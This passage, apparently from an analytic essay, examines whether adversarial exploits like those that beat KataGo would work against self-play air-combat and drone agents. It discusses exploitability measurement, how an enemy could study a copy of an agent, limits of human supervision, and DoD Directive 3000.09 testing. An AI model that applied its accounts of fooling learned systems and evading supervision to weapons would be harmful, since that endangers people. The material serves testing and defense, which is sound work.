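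In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on small drones, with a pursuer trying to keep an evader in its field of view. Under plain self-play, the pursuer eventually succeeded more than 90% of the time in every training run, because the evader stopped finding defenses that worked. Training against a store of past opponents prevented this collapse. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when past opponents are chosen at random, agents waste time on ones too weak or too strong to learn from. Many recent projects therefore favor the harder opponents, as AlphaStar's league did.

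Few of these projects copy the other half of AlphaStar's method, the exploiters. Some papers use the term "league training" for practice against only a mixture of the agent's own policies. Each new generation acts as a kind of exploiter of the earlier ones, since it learns to beat them. But the researchers evaluate the final generation, which has no successor trained to beat it.

### What a thousand fights measure

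*Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (Tasbas, Sahin and Ure, 2023) describes a typical evaluation. The simulator is two-dimensional, and its aircraft fly at 4 to 8 meters per second, about the speed of a bicycle. An agent observes seven numbers: the distance between the aircraft, and each one's heading, speed and angle to the other. It chooses among nine actions, each combining a turn (left, right or none) with a change in speed (faster, slower or none). The simulator adds random errors to the enemy's position and heading. An agent wins by getting close behind its opponent with its nose pointed at the opponent, and a fight with no winner after 200 steps is a tie.

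The researchers trained four agents through self-play, replacing each agent's opponent with a frozen copy of the agent every 50,000 steps. They varied how often the training opponent acted at random. Each agent then flew 1,000 fights against the same opponent, an agent trained without self-play.

| Training opponent's random actions | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 726 | 99 | 175 |
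| 20% | 753 | 102 | 145 |
| 50% | 758 | 109 | 133 |
| 90% | 574 | 309 | 117 |

The first agent won 72.6% of its thousand fights against this opponent, with a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. All four agents were clearly better than the one trained without self-play, and the fourth was clearly the weakest of the four. The differences among the first three could be due to chance.

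The same 1,000 fights reveal nothing about exploitability. Count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The first agent averaged (726 − 99)/1,000 = 0.627 per fight, so its opponent averaged −0.627. A best response does at least as well as any other opponent, so the fights prove that a best response would average at least −0.627. But that was never in doubt. The two sides fly identical aircraft from random starting positions, so the value of the game is zero, and an exact copy of the agent would average zero against it. No opponent can average more than 1. The agent's exploitability ε therefore satisfied

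0 ≤ ε ≤ 1

before the first fight, and it is no more certain after the thousandth.

More fights against the same opponent would not show whether the agent can be exploited. A second agent could act exactly like the first in every situation this opponent creates, but fly straight ahead whenever an enemy circles it at a certain distance. If this opponent never circles, the two agents would have the same expected record even after a million fights, although another opponent could beat the second one every time. KataGo's flaw with rings stayed hidden in the same way.

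Even a perfect test record does not establish how often an agent would lose to an enemy who has studied it. If an agent wins 1,000 out of 1,000 fights against one opponent, its loss rate against that opponent is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If it instead fights 1,000 different opponents drawn at random from some population, the same bound applies to that population. Neither bound covers an enemy who has studied the agent, because that enemy is not a random draw from any population the tester used.

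### Evaluations against several opponents

Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a more realistic simulator and more varied opponents. They trained teams of F-16s and A-4s with JSBSim, an open-source flight model. The A-4 is an older and slower attack aircraft. Each type of aircraft has three policies, one for attacking, one for getting into position behind an enemy and one for escaping. These policies receive data on their own aircraft and the nearest enemy, and they control the stick, rudder, throttle and gun. A fourth policy, the commander, selects among them.

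In 1,000 fights at each team size, the trained teams won 90% with three aircraft on each side and 83% with ten. Their opponents used the same three kinds of policy but picked among them at random, choosing to attack 70% of the time. The commander had trained against the same kind of opponent, except that it attacked only 40% of the time. The test therefore shows mainly that choosing tactics deliberately works better than choosing them at random. No opponent used a tactic outside those three kinds of policy.

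Lockheed Martin's team tried to anticipate its rivals before the AlphaDogfight final. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), each version of its agent flew 100 fights against each of three opponents, chosen because they resembled earlier versions of competitors' agents. The team entered the version with the best margin of wins over losses, and it finished second, behind Heron's Falco. Testing against stand-ins for known rivals is useful, but it can't show how an agent will perform against what those rivals have learned since.

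### Population training on small drones

*Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a varied population of opponents helps. One drone weighing about 40 grams chases another in a space the size of a small room. In simulation, the pursuer has ten seconds to get within ten centimeters of the evader. Each policy receives 24 numbers describing its own drone's orientation, movement and position, and its opponent's relative position and velocity. It sets the drone's thrust and target rotation rate about each of its three axes fifty times a second.

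The researchers trained pursuers and evaders over 13 generations in three ways. The first method used only the latest opponent, and the second chose equally among all the opponents so far. The third gave more weight to difficult ones, choosing opponent j with probability

p_j = 0.7/N + 0.3 · (1 − w_j)² / Σ_k (1 − w_k)²

where N is the number of opponents, w_j is the agent's win rate against opponent j, and the sum covers all N. The second term is AlphaStar's weighting. The first ensures that an agent keeps practicing against opponents it already beats.

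Each method's final pursuer and evader then played the final policies of the other two methods, with 1,024 episodes per pairing in each of three training runs. A method's score is the lower of its pursuer's and evader's win rates, so a strong pursuer can't make up for a weak evader.

| Training opponents | Score from the usual starting positions | Score from 60 varied starting positions |
|---|---|---|
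| Latest opponent only | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| All opponents equally | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Difficult opponents favored | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Training against a population made the agents better against opponents they had never met. But none of those opponents had trained to beat these agents, so the scores do not show that the population methods lowered exploitability. Every score also fell when only the drones' starting positions changed (second column), and an enemy could do much more than that.

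Measuring exploitability more directly would have taken little extra training. Each policy in a generation trained for 50 million steps, and a full run took 1.3 billion, so training one more pursuer against the finished evader would have added about 4%. In Go, an attack that used about 5% as much training as the victim beat the most heavily defended version of KataGo at moderate search. The new pursuer should probably start from random behavior. Each generation of drones started as a copy of the one before, and in Gleave and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, opponents that started out competent never found the exploit.

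The study did find one flaw in the third method, which gave difficult opponents extra weight. Its pursuers were worse than those from the second method at catching an evader that hovered in place. They had trained against hovering, circling and figure-eight targets, but the training software counted all of these as a single opponent. Once the pursuers did well against the moving targets, they trained less against all three kinds of target, including the hovering one they had not mastered. The flaw disappeared when the researchers counted hovering separately. Tang and colleagues likewise report that favoring difficult opponents made their drones slightly more vulnerable to simple scripted opponents, though the size of the effect is unclear from their figures. Both teams noticed the weakness because they also tested very simple opponents, which an evaluation against only the strongest agents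 would have left out.

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues also flew the policies on real drones 42 times. The pursuer caught a hovering evader in all five attempts. A person controlled the opponent in six flights, three as pursuer and three as evader, and lost all of them. The person could command only the drone's overall velocity, which made it less agile, and had little chance to look for a weakness in so few flights.

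### The one study that trained an attacker

Jiang (2026), in *UC-PSRO*, simulated 25 drones crossing a map to reach a target, opposed by three air-defense sites, three mobile interceptors and two jammers. The mission succeeded if at least 30% of the original drones were at the target at the same time. One swarm trained against interceptors that always chased the nearest drone. Another trained against a growing population of learned interceptors, and also had to learn to follow a commander's changing priorities, such as speed or survival.

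Jiang then froze each swarm and trained new interceptors from scratch, rewarding them for reducing the swarm's reward. Over 20 episodes, the interceptors averaged −0.39 against the swarm trained on fixed interceptors and +0.24 against the one trained on a population. A higher figure means a more successful attack, so the population-trained swarm did slightly worse. Jiang considers the two results statistically indistinguishable. Based on the published standard deviations (1.08 and 0.31), they are about 2.5 standard errors apart, which is more than chance would usually produce in 20 episodes. But each swarm seems to have faced interceptors from only one training run, and another run could easily reverse the result.

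The attack was also weak. The new interceptors trained for at most 128,000 steps (80 updates of eight episodes each), while the adversaries that beat the simulated robots trained for 20 million. The attack controlled only the three interceptors, since the air-defense sites can't move. Jiang acknowledges that this may be too little training for a difference between the swarms to appear.

More fundamentally, the population-trained swarm hardly ever completed its mission, so an attacker could gain little by disrupting it. In the main experiment, the swarm succeeded in at most 1% of episodes, compared with 23% to 35% for the swarm trained on fixed interceptors. A handwritten controller, which steered toward the target and away from threats, succeeded in practically every episode, but Jiang did not train an attacker against it.

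An earlier version of the experiment seemed to show that population training made the swarm about ten times less exploitable. Jiang withdrew that result after discovering that both swarms had learned to stay away from the target. The reward penalized them for approaching its defenses and gave them nothing for finishing the mission. The apparent advantage came from small differences in how they stayed away. A weapon that avoids every fight might look very hard to exploit, so a measurement of exploitability means little without the mission success rate.

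No study has shown that population training lowers exploitability in a combat simulator. The closest positive evidence comes from the video game Street Fighter II, where Ding found that an agent trained only in the single-player game was easier to exploit than almost all of the agents trained in two-player competition. A new exploiter still beat the agents trained in two-player competition nearly every time.

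### Simplified weapons and sensors

Most of these simulators make shooting much too easy. In Selmonaj and colleagues' simulator, the gun covers a zone 3.5 kilometers long and eight degrees wide, nearly four times as long as the one in AlphaDogfight and several times as wide. An aircraft inside the zone has an 80% chance of being destroyed in each hundredth of a second, so its chance of surviving three hundredths is under 1%. Agents trained this way learn to avoid an unrealistic gun, so an exploit that depends on it might not work against a real one, and resistance to attacks in the simulator might not carry over either. Selmonaj and colleagues also leave out missiles, while Chai and colleagues assume that missiles never miss once they have locked on.

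Sensors are just as simplified. The errors in Tasbas and colleagues' simulator are random and independent, so an agent can reduce them by comparing several observations. At one high noise level, the agent's best score rose from 44 to 70 when it was shown its last eight observations instead of only the latest. A decoy could produce errors that all point the same way, which more observations would not remove. The small drones did not face this problem even in real flights, because cameras around the room measured their positions.

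Work on combat beyond visual range, where sensors and missiles matter most, is at an earlier stage. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) trains teams against a growing pool of opponents that starts with a rule-based expert. In *BVR Sim*, Sun and Tan (2026) released an open simulator with the F-15, F-16, F/A-18 and F-22, adjustable sensors and weapons, and scripted opponents. Anyone could use it to train an adversary against a frozen agent, but their experiments only confirm that standard training methods run in it.

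## Which conditions of the game exploits would hold in combat

Nobody has published a search for exploits against an AI fighter pilot, so any forecast of how one might be beaten has to start from the games, some of which are much better evidence than others. Only Go provides a clean example of a weak player reliably beating a superhuman program. But the attackers in Go had advantages that an enemy in war might lack, chiefly a copy of the program and as many practice games as their computing budget allowed.

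### How much each game proves

Scientific American quotes KataGo's developer, David Wu, as calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". The evidence for that description is better in Go than in any other game, because KataGo was far stronger than any person, the adversary that beat it lost to a novice, and the researchers measured the adversary's win rate over a thousand games. The simulated robots are the clearest example of how an exploit can work, but they were never near the level of human athletes. OpenAI Five lost ten times to one team, whose players were probably very good at Dota 2. AlphaStar was not superhuman, and DeepMind hid it from its opponents, so they had little chance to work on a weakness.

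By contrast, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which each player sees only part of the map. After training for seven days on four graphics processors, the agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month run on the public ladder. It also beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

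| Program | Better than the best people in ordinary play? | What its opponents had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated humanoids | No | A copy and unlimited games | Adversaries that hardly stood up won most games in some contests |
| KataGo | Yes | A copy and about a million games | An adversary that loses to novices won over 95% of games, and people then learned its method |
| OpenAI Five | Probably, under restricted rules | Four days of public play | One team won ten games, and nearly all the others won none |
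| AlphaStar | No | Games against an opponent that most of them could not identify | It lost about a third of its final games, but nobody tested repeated play |
| Generals.io agent | Yes | Two months of public play and long matches | The two strongest people lost most of their games |

The player who lost 189–67 had 256 games to find a reliable trick, over twelve times as many as each professional had against ROA-Star, and still won only about a quarter of them. That is decent evidence against the idea that any self-play agent will lose to whoever keeps trying. But a computer, rather than a persistent human player, found the ring exploit in Go. According to TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI after a computer program finds its weakness*, this somewhat tarnishes Kellin Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games. It would not matter in war, because an enemy can use a computer too.

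### A copy to practice on

The attack on KataGo needed gray-box access to the program, which an attacker can download in minutes. Discover's *Adversarial Attack Beats Near-Superhuman AI Go Player* points out that nobody outside Google has such access to AlphaGo. Military software would be at least as secret, so this condition is harder to meet in war.

A state could still get access to an enemy's combat agent by capturing a weapon, buying one through an export deal, or stealing the software from the developer. There appears to be no public case of an enemy recovering a learned combat agent and training against it, and capture alone wouldn't be enough. The developer may have encrypted the software. Wang and colleagues needed only the rules of Go to simulate the game, but an attacker with a working copy of a combat agent would need a simulator that gives it realistic sensor readings and makes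 the aircraft respond as the real one does.

An adversary would have a strong incentive to obtain a copy of a weapon's software. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a coauthor of the attack on KataGo, told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in June 2023 that there would be "extreme value in obtaining copies of the recognition code" that weapons use. He gave the examples of a printed pattern that makes a weapon mistake a tank for an ostrich and another that makes it mistake a lamppost for a tank (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). These attacks deceive the weapon's perception, but a copy of its software would be just as useful for finding flaws in its tactics.

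An enemy may also be able to find a system's weaknesses by studying a similar one. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) reports that developers who adapt a public model to a military task usually retrain only a small part of the network. An enemy can therefore download the public model, look for weaknesses and expect many of them to remain after the retraining. Models that a military develops in secure facilities are probably safer, but they cost more. This danger applies mainly to image recognition, because developers have no obvious public model to start from when they build a system to choose a fighter aircraft's tactics. In Go, the adversarial program trained against KataGo won only a few percent of its games against other programs, but Pelrine could adapt its strategy because he understood the idea behind it. An enemy that can study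 only an imperfect substitute might likewise need a person who understands the attack well enough to adapt it.

In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, Ismail (2022) proves that no superhuman general AI can exist if a rational human opponent has access to its source code, and so can take its strategy as given, while the AI cannot do the same to the human. The result is plausible in a symmetric zero-sum game, where a player who knows the other's policy can choose a best response and at least break even. But the theorem assumes a perfectly rational opponent, who finds the best response without effort, and no person could work one out by reading KataGo's network. Ismail concludes that research on such AI should be widely accessible, but the same reasoning gives a weapon's owner a reason to keep its code secret.

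### Many cheap attempts

The adversary lost an enormous number of games while it learned to beat KataGo, and the only cost was electricity. A pilot who tries an odd maneuver against an armed autonomous aircraft may not survive if it fails. This is the most natural objection to applying the game results to war, and it is a good one as long as the enemy has no copy of the aircraft's AI to practice against.

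Once the enemy has a copy, it can do most of its practice offline, a danger that Feldman and colleagues also stress. It then needs real fights only to test the exploits it has found in simulation. Some would fail in a real fight. A trap that depends on exact timing, for example, may not work if there is wind, sensor noise or a slightly wrong model of the aircraft, and the attacker would discover this only by risking a real aircraft.

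If the enemy has no copy of the agent, the number of attempts it gets depends on the kind of weapon. Advanced fighters rarely fight each other, so an enemy might see a given agent in action only a few times, much like the average team that faced OpenAI Five. It would probably meet cheap drones far more often. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that Ukraine had tens of thousands of drones on the front lines, most of them under remote control. If a force of that size ran on one learned policy, the large numbers that are supposed to be a strength of autonomous drones would also let the enemy practice against that policy every day. Enemy soldiers could share what they observed, as Dota 2 players did on Reddit, and could send up cheap drones of their own to see how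 the policy reacted.

### A policy that stays fixed

KataGo's weights did not change while the adversary trained. Whether a weapon's software would also stay unchanged for that long depends on how fast its owner can notice a problem, fix it and distribute the fix.

There are technical reasons for optimism. *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* describes a shift toward weapons that armed forces can reprogram in the middle of a conflict. Scharre (2023) recounts a precedent from poker in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*. During a match against the program Libratus, professionals occasionally found parts of the game that it had not worked out and played badly. Its developers ran new calculations on those parts while the professionals slept.

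But Libratus's developers could see where their program had gone wrong, and they had a method for calculating good play in the missing parts. An air force that loses drones may have no recording of their last minute, and it would have to work out whether the cause was an exploit, bad luck, jamming or an ordinary missile. Training can also take too long. Feldman and colleagues mention that AlphaGo Zero, a successor of the program that beat Lee Sedol, needed about 40 days and 29 million games of self-play, which they consider too slow for rapid updates. Retraining against one known exploit can be much quicker, as it was in Go, but the new version still has to pass its safety tests before it flies. Skipping those tests to field a repair sooner would be risky. The paper on the Pentagon's software warns that a single faulty update could set off failures across connected systems.

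A weapon's policy would probably stay unchanged for days or weeks. That is less time than researchers have had with KataGo, but it may be enough for an enemy who prepared the exploit before the war and kept it secret.

### Freedom to create strange situations

The game exploits depended on the opponent being able to create situations the AI handled badly. This condition is easier to meet in war than in any of the games. A Go player can only place a stone on a legal point or pass, while an enemy in war can use decoys, smoke, jamming, odd formations and anything else its engineers and soldiers can think of.

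A test of a DARPA detection system shows how little preparation an exploit can take. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts the test from Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a sensor to train its software to recognize people. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to reach the sensor and touch it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The system detected none of them.

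The Marines had no copy of the software and no practice runs, but they knew exactly what it had trained on because they were the people in its training data. The system only had to recognize people and had no opponent in training, so its failure is not evidence about self-play. Scharre also told the magazine that the result did not represent what AI could do by 2023. Even so, people who know what a system's training included can often guess what it left out.

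Physics is the main reason to doubt that the game exploits would carry over to air combat. The robots' adversaries won by lying on the ground, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and a strange maneuver uses up speed or altitude that its pilot will soon need. Many of the oddest maneuvers would get the attacker shot down before they confused the opponent. An exploit in the air would more likely resemble the bamboo-joint attack in Go, in which a sequence of reasonable-looking moves leads the victim into a situation it misjudges.

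However, physics also restricts what training can cover. KataGo trained under the same rules it later played by, but flight hours are expensive, so a combat agent has to learn mostly in a simulator with simplified weapons and sensors. It will then meet real situations that the simulator could not produce. *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018) warns that reinforcement learning agents might misbehave in rare weather, after a change in human habits, or when an enemy feeds their sensors something strange. OpenAI Five had trouble with far milder changes. Scharre explains that each time the makers of Dota 2 updated the game, OpenAI's developers had to adapt the network by hand, in what they called surgery. An enemy would not publish the details of a new missile the way the makers of Dota 2 publish their updates.

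### What a supervisor could catch

Rules and human supervisors might stop an exploit that the agent fails to detect. In Go, the adversary often needs more than a hundred moves to surround a ring, and TechSpot reports that Pelrine thinks a person would easily spot the trap. A supervisor with permission to overrule KataGo could have saved most of those games, but only by watching the board. A supervisor who relied on KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances would have had almost no warning.

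Combat leaves people much less time to intervene. Simpson, in *AlphaGo’s Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, imagines a future ship defense that must hit 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve each shot. The operator would formally be in control but would have only five milliseconds per target, too little time to judge any of the shots. Scharre, in the interview with Rodriguez, compares the people in such a war to coaches on the sidelines, who can change the general instructions but not the play in progress. He adds that war has no equivalent of the trading halts that stock exchanges can impose when computers drive prices too far too fast.

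Even with enough time, a supervisor may struggle to tell a brilliant move from a blunder that an enemy has provoked, because both may look like something no sensible person would do. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a 37th move that it estimated a human would choose only once in 10,000 times. Fan Hui, a professional who was judging the match, at first thought the move was bad, but it helped win the game. Simpson expects military AI to produce similar surprises and sees much of its value in them. He is writing about software that advises commanders, but anyone who supervises a weapon faces the same problem. Supervisors who overrule every strange action lose part of the machine's value, but they provide no protection against exploits if they allow them all.

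Automatic rules are fast enough because they run on the same computer, but they catch only what their authors foresaw. They can also create new flaws, as KataGo's rule against early passing did.

### When the slower system wins more often

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, once asked, if a competitor hands its decisions to machines "and their decisions are bad, but they're faster, how would we respond?" Scharre quoted this to Rodriguez to explain why armed forces may feel forced to match each other's speed. The answer depends on how often the machines decide badly, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows.

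Suppose a fast autonomous agent wins 95% of ordinary fights but only 20% of fights in which the enemy uses an exploit. A slower system under human supervision wins 70% of ordinary fights and 60% against the exploit, because the supervisor often notices what is happening. If the exploit appears in a share q of all fights, the expected win rates are

fast: 0.95(1 − q) + 0.20q = 0.95 − 0.75q

slow: 0.70(1 − q) + 0.60q = 0.70 − 0.10q

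They are equal at q = 0.25/0.65, or about 38%.

| Share of fights with the exploit | Fast agent wins | Slower system wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 70% |
| 20% | 80% | 68% |
| 38% | 66% | 66% |
| 60% | 50% | 64% |
| 100% | 20% | 60% |

In general the break-even share is g/(g + h), where g is the fast agent's lead in ordinary fights and h is its deficit when the enemy uses the exploit. Here g is 25 percentage points and h is 40, so the share is 38%. This result depends heavily on whether the supervisor can catch the failure. If the failure happened too fast for anyone to notice and the slower system won only 25% of fights against the exploit, h would shrink to 5 points and the break-even share would rise to 83%, because supervision would slow the system while giving it almost no protection.

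A share of 38% is worth worrying about because the enemy decides how often to use an exploit. If exploits turned up at random, that share would be too high to worry about. The enemy might hold an exploit back for an important battle, or use it sparingly so that the other side doesn't notice. Otherwise, it has every reason to use a working exploit in nearly every fight until the other side repairs the flaw.

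The share of fights in which an exploit appears then depends on how quickly the enemy finds exploits and how quickly the defender fixes them. Suppose the enemy needs x days to find a new exploit after each repair, and the defender needs y days to notice and fix it. If fights are spread evenly over time, the exploit appears in a share y/(x + y) of them. The fast agent does worse when y is more than 0.625 times x. For example, if the enemy needs 40 days to find each new exploit, the fast agent remains the better choice as long as the defender notices and fixes each one in less than 25 days.

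Go gives mixed evidence on whether attackers or defenders would win such a race. KataGo needed about three months of training to resist one ring attack, while an attacker with a hundred processors could have trained the next one in about three days. But only a tiny part of KataGo's training was devoted to rings, and when Tseng and colleagues concentrated on the problem, repairs took far less computation than finding the attacks.

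Nobody has measured any of these win rates for a real weapon. The fast agent's win rate against the exploit is the hardest to guess. Speed might even lower it if quick control lets the agent win in training without learning much strategy, as may have happened with AlphaStar.

### One flaw across a fleet

Human pilots are exploitable too. Banger had learned to avoid the head-on gun attacks that Falco used, and other pilots from the same schools presumably share that habit. Critics of autonomous weapons should compare them with pilots who have such weaknesses, because no air force has pilots without them.

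Pilots who learn from the same manual still fly differently, and one who survives a new trick can warn the rest that evening. Copies of one program make the same mistake in the same situation until someone changes the program. Feldman and colleagues call this a monoculture with a predictable single point of failure, and trace it to the habit of picking the one model that scores best. Eckersley similarly argues that an enemy who can hack one drone and take it over may be able to do the same to every drone with the same code.

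The Patriot air defense system is the usual historical comparison. In 2003, a Patriot battery mistakenly shot down a British Tornado jet. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that this failure lay in one battery's identification system, whereas today it would repeat on every unit running the same AI model. The article may overstate the difference, because Scharre mentions a couple of such Patriot incidents in 2003, so the problem was probably not confined to one battery. Shared software was a risk before neural networks, and learned tactics add a flaw that nobody can find by reading the code.

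A shared flaw makes it more likely that all the aircraft fail together. Suppose an air force sends 100 fast agents into 100 separate fights, with the win rates from the example above, and the enemy has a one-in-five chance of knowing an exploit for any given policy. If all the aircraft run one policy, the air force has a four-in-five chance of winning about 95 fights and a one-in-five chance of winning about 20, for an average of 80. If the aircraft are divided equally among five policies whose flaws are unrelated, the average is still 80, but the chance that the enemy knows exploits for all five is one in 3,125. The chance that it knows an exploit for at least one rises to 67%, and each exploited policy means about 15 fewer wins. Commanders would usually prefer frequent small losses to a one-in-five chance of losing most of the fights.

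The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the agents are unrelated. The ring strategy worked against Go programs from several developers, and five combat agents trained in the same simulator might also share most of their flaws. Feldman and colleagues suggest deliberately growing networks with different structures so that an enemy can't predict them. Scharre favors cross-checks for the gravest decisions, using algorithms that share neither code nor data.

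Variety also has drawbacks. According to CNAS (2025), the Washington think tank where Scharre works, autonomous drones with different algorithms may classify the same object differently and fail to agree on what to do, even while in constant contact. A mixed fleet also requires training, testing and repairing several agents.

### Arguments over what games teach about war

Armed forces took an interest in game-playing AI well before anyone had used an adversary to beat it. According to a report in The Economist, relayed by American Go E-Journal's *Go Spotting* (2019), a workshop at the Chinese Academy of Military Science concluded from AlphaGo's victory that an AI could devise better tactics than a human player. In 2020, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory took the results in Dota 2 and StarCraft II as a sign that similar AI could help to command forces in battles too fast and complex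 for people. They wrote that such AI had outperformed world champions in such games, which is fair for Dota 2 but overstates AlphaStar's results in StarCraft II.

Scharre makes the fullest case for learning from games. He argues that AI agents show the same strengths in one game after another: speed, precision, coordination, attention to the whole map and unemotional judgment about when to take risks. These strengths would all be valuable in combat, though he doesn't expect the algorithms themselves to transfer. A pattern across many games is also better evidence than a single victory. He finds that the agents share a weakness too. They cope badly with small changes to a game, which he warns "could prove fatal in combat". He mentions that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its public games but not that one team beat it ten times, which would have strengthened his warning.

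People also argued early on that an enemy would deliberately exploit such weaknesses. Eckersley, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in 2018, had the Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft agents in mind when he advised armed forces to keep machine learning out of target selection and fire control for the near future. MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019) described how OpenAI Five had impressed Michael Kanaan, an Air Force officer who worked on military AI. It also warned that an enemy who knows how an algorithm works could make it useless or turn it against its owner. Its examples were all about perception, such as road markings that sent a Tesla into the oncoming lane and a model turtle that software took for a rifle. Russell's evidence to the House of Lords was also about perception, and he didn't mention Go even though he had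 helped write the paper on KataGo. The public case that enemies could exploit weapons therefore rests mostly on examples of fooled cameras, although the Go defeats are better evidence about tactics.

Kanaan remarked that "war is far more complex than some video game", and others have argued the same. Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) compared games with the Air Force's processes for planning and directing operations in a RAND study, *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, and found the two very different. They argued that game-playing programs become superhuman by exploiting regularities, and that nature and the enemy keep breaking those regularities in military tasks.

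The disorder of war is a strong reason to doubt that success in a game predicts success in war. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss the defeats, because the ring attack worked by breaking a regularity that KataGo had come to rely on. However, disorder could also spoil an exploit that needs everything to go as planned. The argument from disorder also applies more to decisions made at headquarters than to dogfights. A dogfight has a few controls, a clear result and the same physics every time, which makes it more like a game than most of what an air force does.

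*Policy Roundtable: Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, in Texas National Security Review, notes that a program had to start again with each new game, while a person carries some understanding over. War constantly demands judgment in unfamiliar conditions. Hunter and Bowen (2023) go further in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, arguing that command in war requires abductive reasoning, which means finding the most plausible explanation for incomplete evidence. Machine learning is inductive and generalizes from examples, so they conclude that more data and computing power will not close the gap. If they are right, commanders should not hand decisions to such systems even if no enemy ever finds an exploit. But their argument depends on a sharp distinction between the two kinds of reasoning, and it is unclear which kind is needed to choose a fighter aircraft's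 next turn.

Timing is another reason for doubt. Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that AI already speeds up American targeting in Iran, but questions whether the US military can soon build it into physical autonomous systems. If that takes many years, the agents eventually used in combat may have little in common with those that lost at Go.

*For the Military, Destroying the Earth in Games May Help to Save the Real World* (2020), a Nextgov opinion piece about a contest to find strategies that break commercial games, predicts that players would soon notice any such strategy, and that people would find a counter to it or the developer would patch it. Many tricks in video games do end that way, but the ring attack still worked after a year and a half of patches to KataGo.

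## Testing autonomous weapons against opponents trained to beat them

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires enough testing to give confidence that an autonomous weapon will function "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An exploiter trained against one particular agent is about as adaptive as an adversary can be. But the directive doesn't specify a method or amount of effort, so a tester could probably satisfy it with a few days of flights against pilots who play the enemy.

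### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

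Weapons exempt from this review include operator-supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. An aircraft that learned all its maneuvers through self-play could therefore skip the senior review if a person chose its targets. The Go defeats give reason to look for flaws in those maneuvers. The directive's testing rules would still apply to the aircraft.

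After a weapon's first operational tests, any change must be appropriately tested to confirm that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. The Pentagon's operational test office can order extra tests of any new mode of operation, and some changes may require retesting the whole system. The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. The directive does not specify how much retraining makes an algorithm substantially different.

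These retesting rules mainly address weapons that attack the wrong target. The directive lists decoys, jamming and other enemy countermeasures as causes of failure, but it defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still completing the mission. If an enemy lures an aircraft into a fatal turn, the aircraft has failed without making an unintended attack. The clause on adaptive adversaries covers that case, but an update could make the aircraft easier to lure without weakening any safety feature.

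In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the testing. Legislation summarized by the Emerging Technology Observatory calls for notifying Congress within 30 days of any waiver. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review (DefenseScoop, 2023).

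The Pentagon may soon revise the 2023 text. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave it 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in June that Senator Ruben Gallego had asked the Pentagon how it would prevent a rushed rewrite from putting American and allied personnel at risk. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published suggestions for it. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text seems to have been published by early December.

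Congress may also put much of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft on June 10 that keeps the phrase about adaptive adversaries and requires a fail-safe way to take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses. This could help a great deal with exploits, because investigators who would attribute one lost aircraft to bad luck might notice a pattern in ten similar losses recorded together.

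Other governments use similarly general language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the British military's rule of "appropriate human oversight" with NATO's principle that people must apply appropriate judgment and care and remain clearly responsible. These phrases concern supervision and don't specify how hard testers should try to beat a weapon.

### A test built from the game cases

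The experiments in Go and other games suggest a procedure that would give the phrase "adaptive adversaries" a definite meaning:

1. The testers freeze the agent, along with the handwritten rules, limits and alarms that will surround it in service.
2. They state in advance how much computation the exploiters may use, what access they have to the agent, and what counts as beating it.
3. They train many exploiters against the frozen system.
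4. Human experts study the fights that the exploiters won and try to win the same way, first in a simulator and then, where it is safe, in real aircraft.
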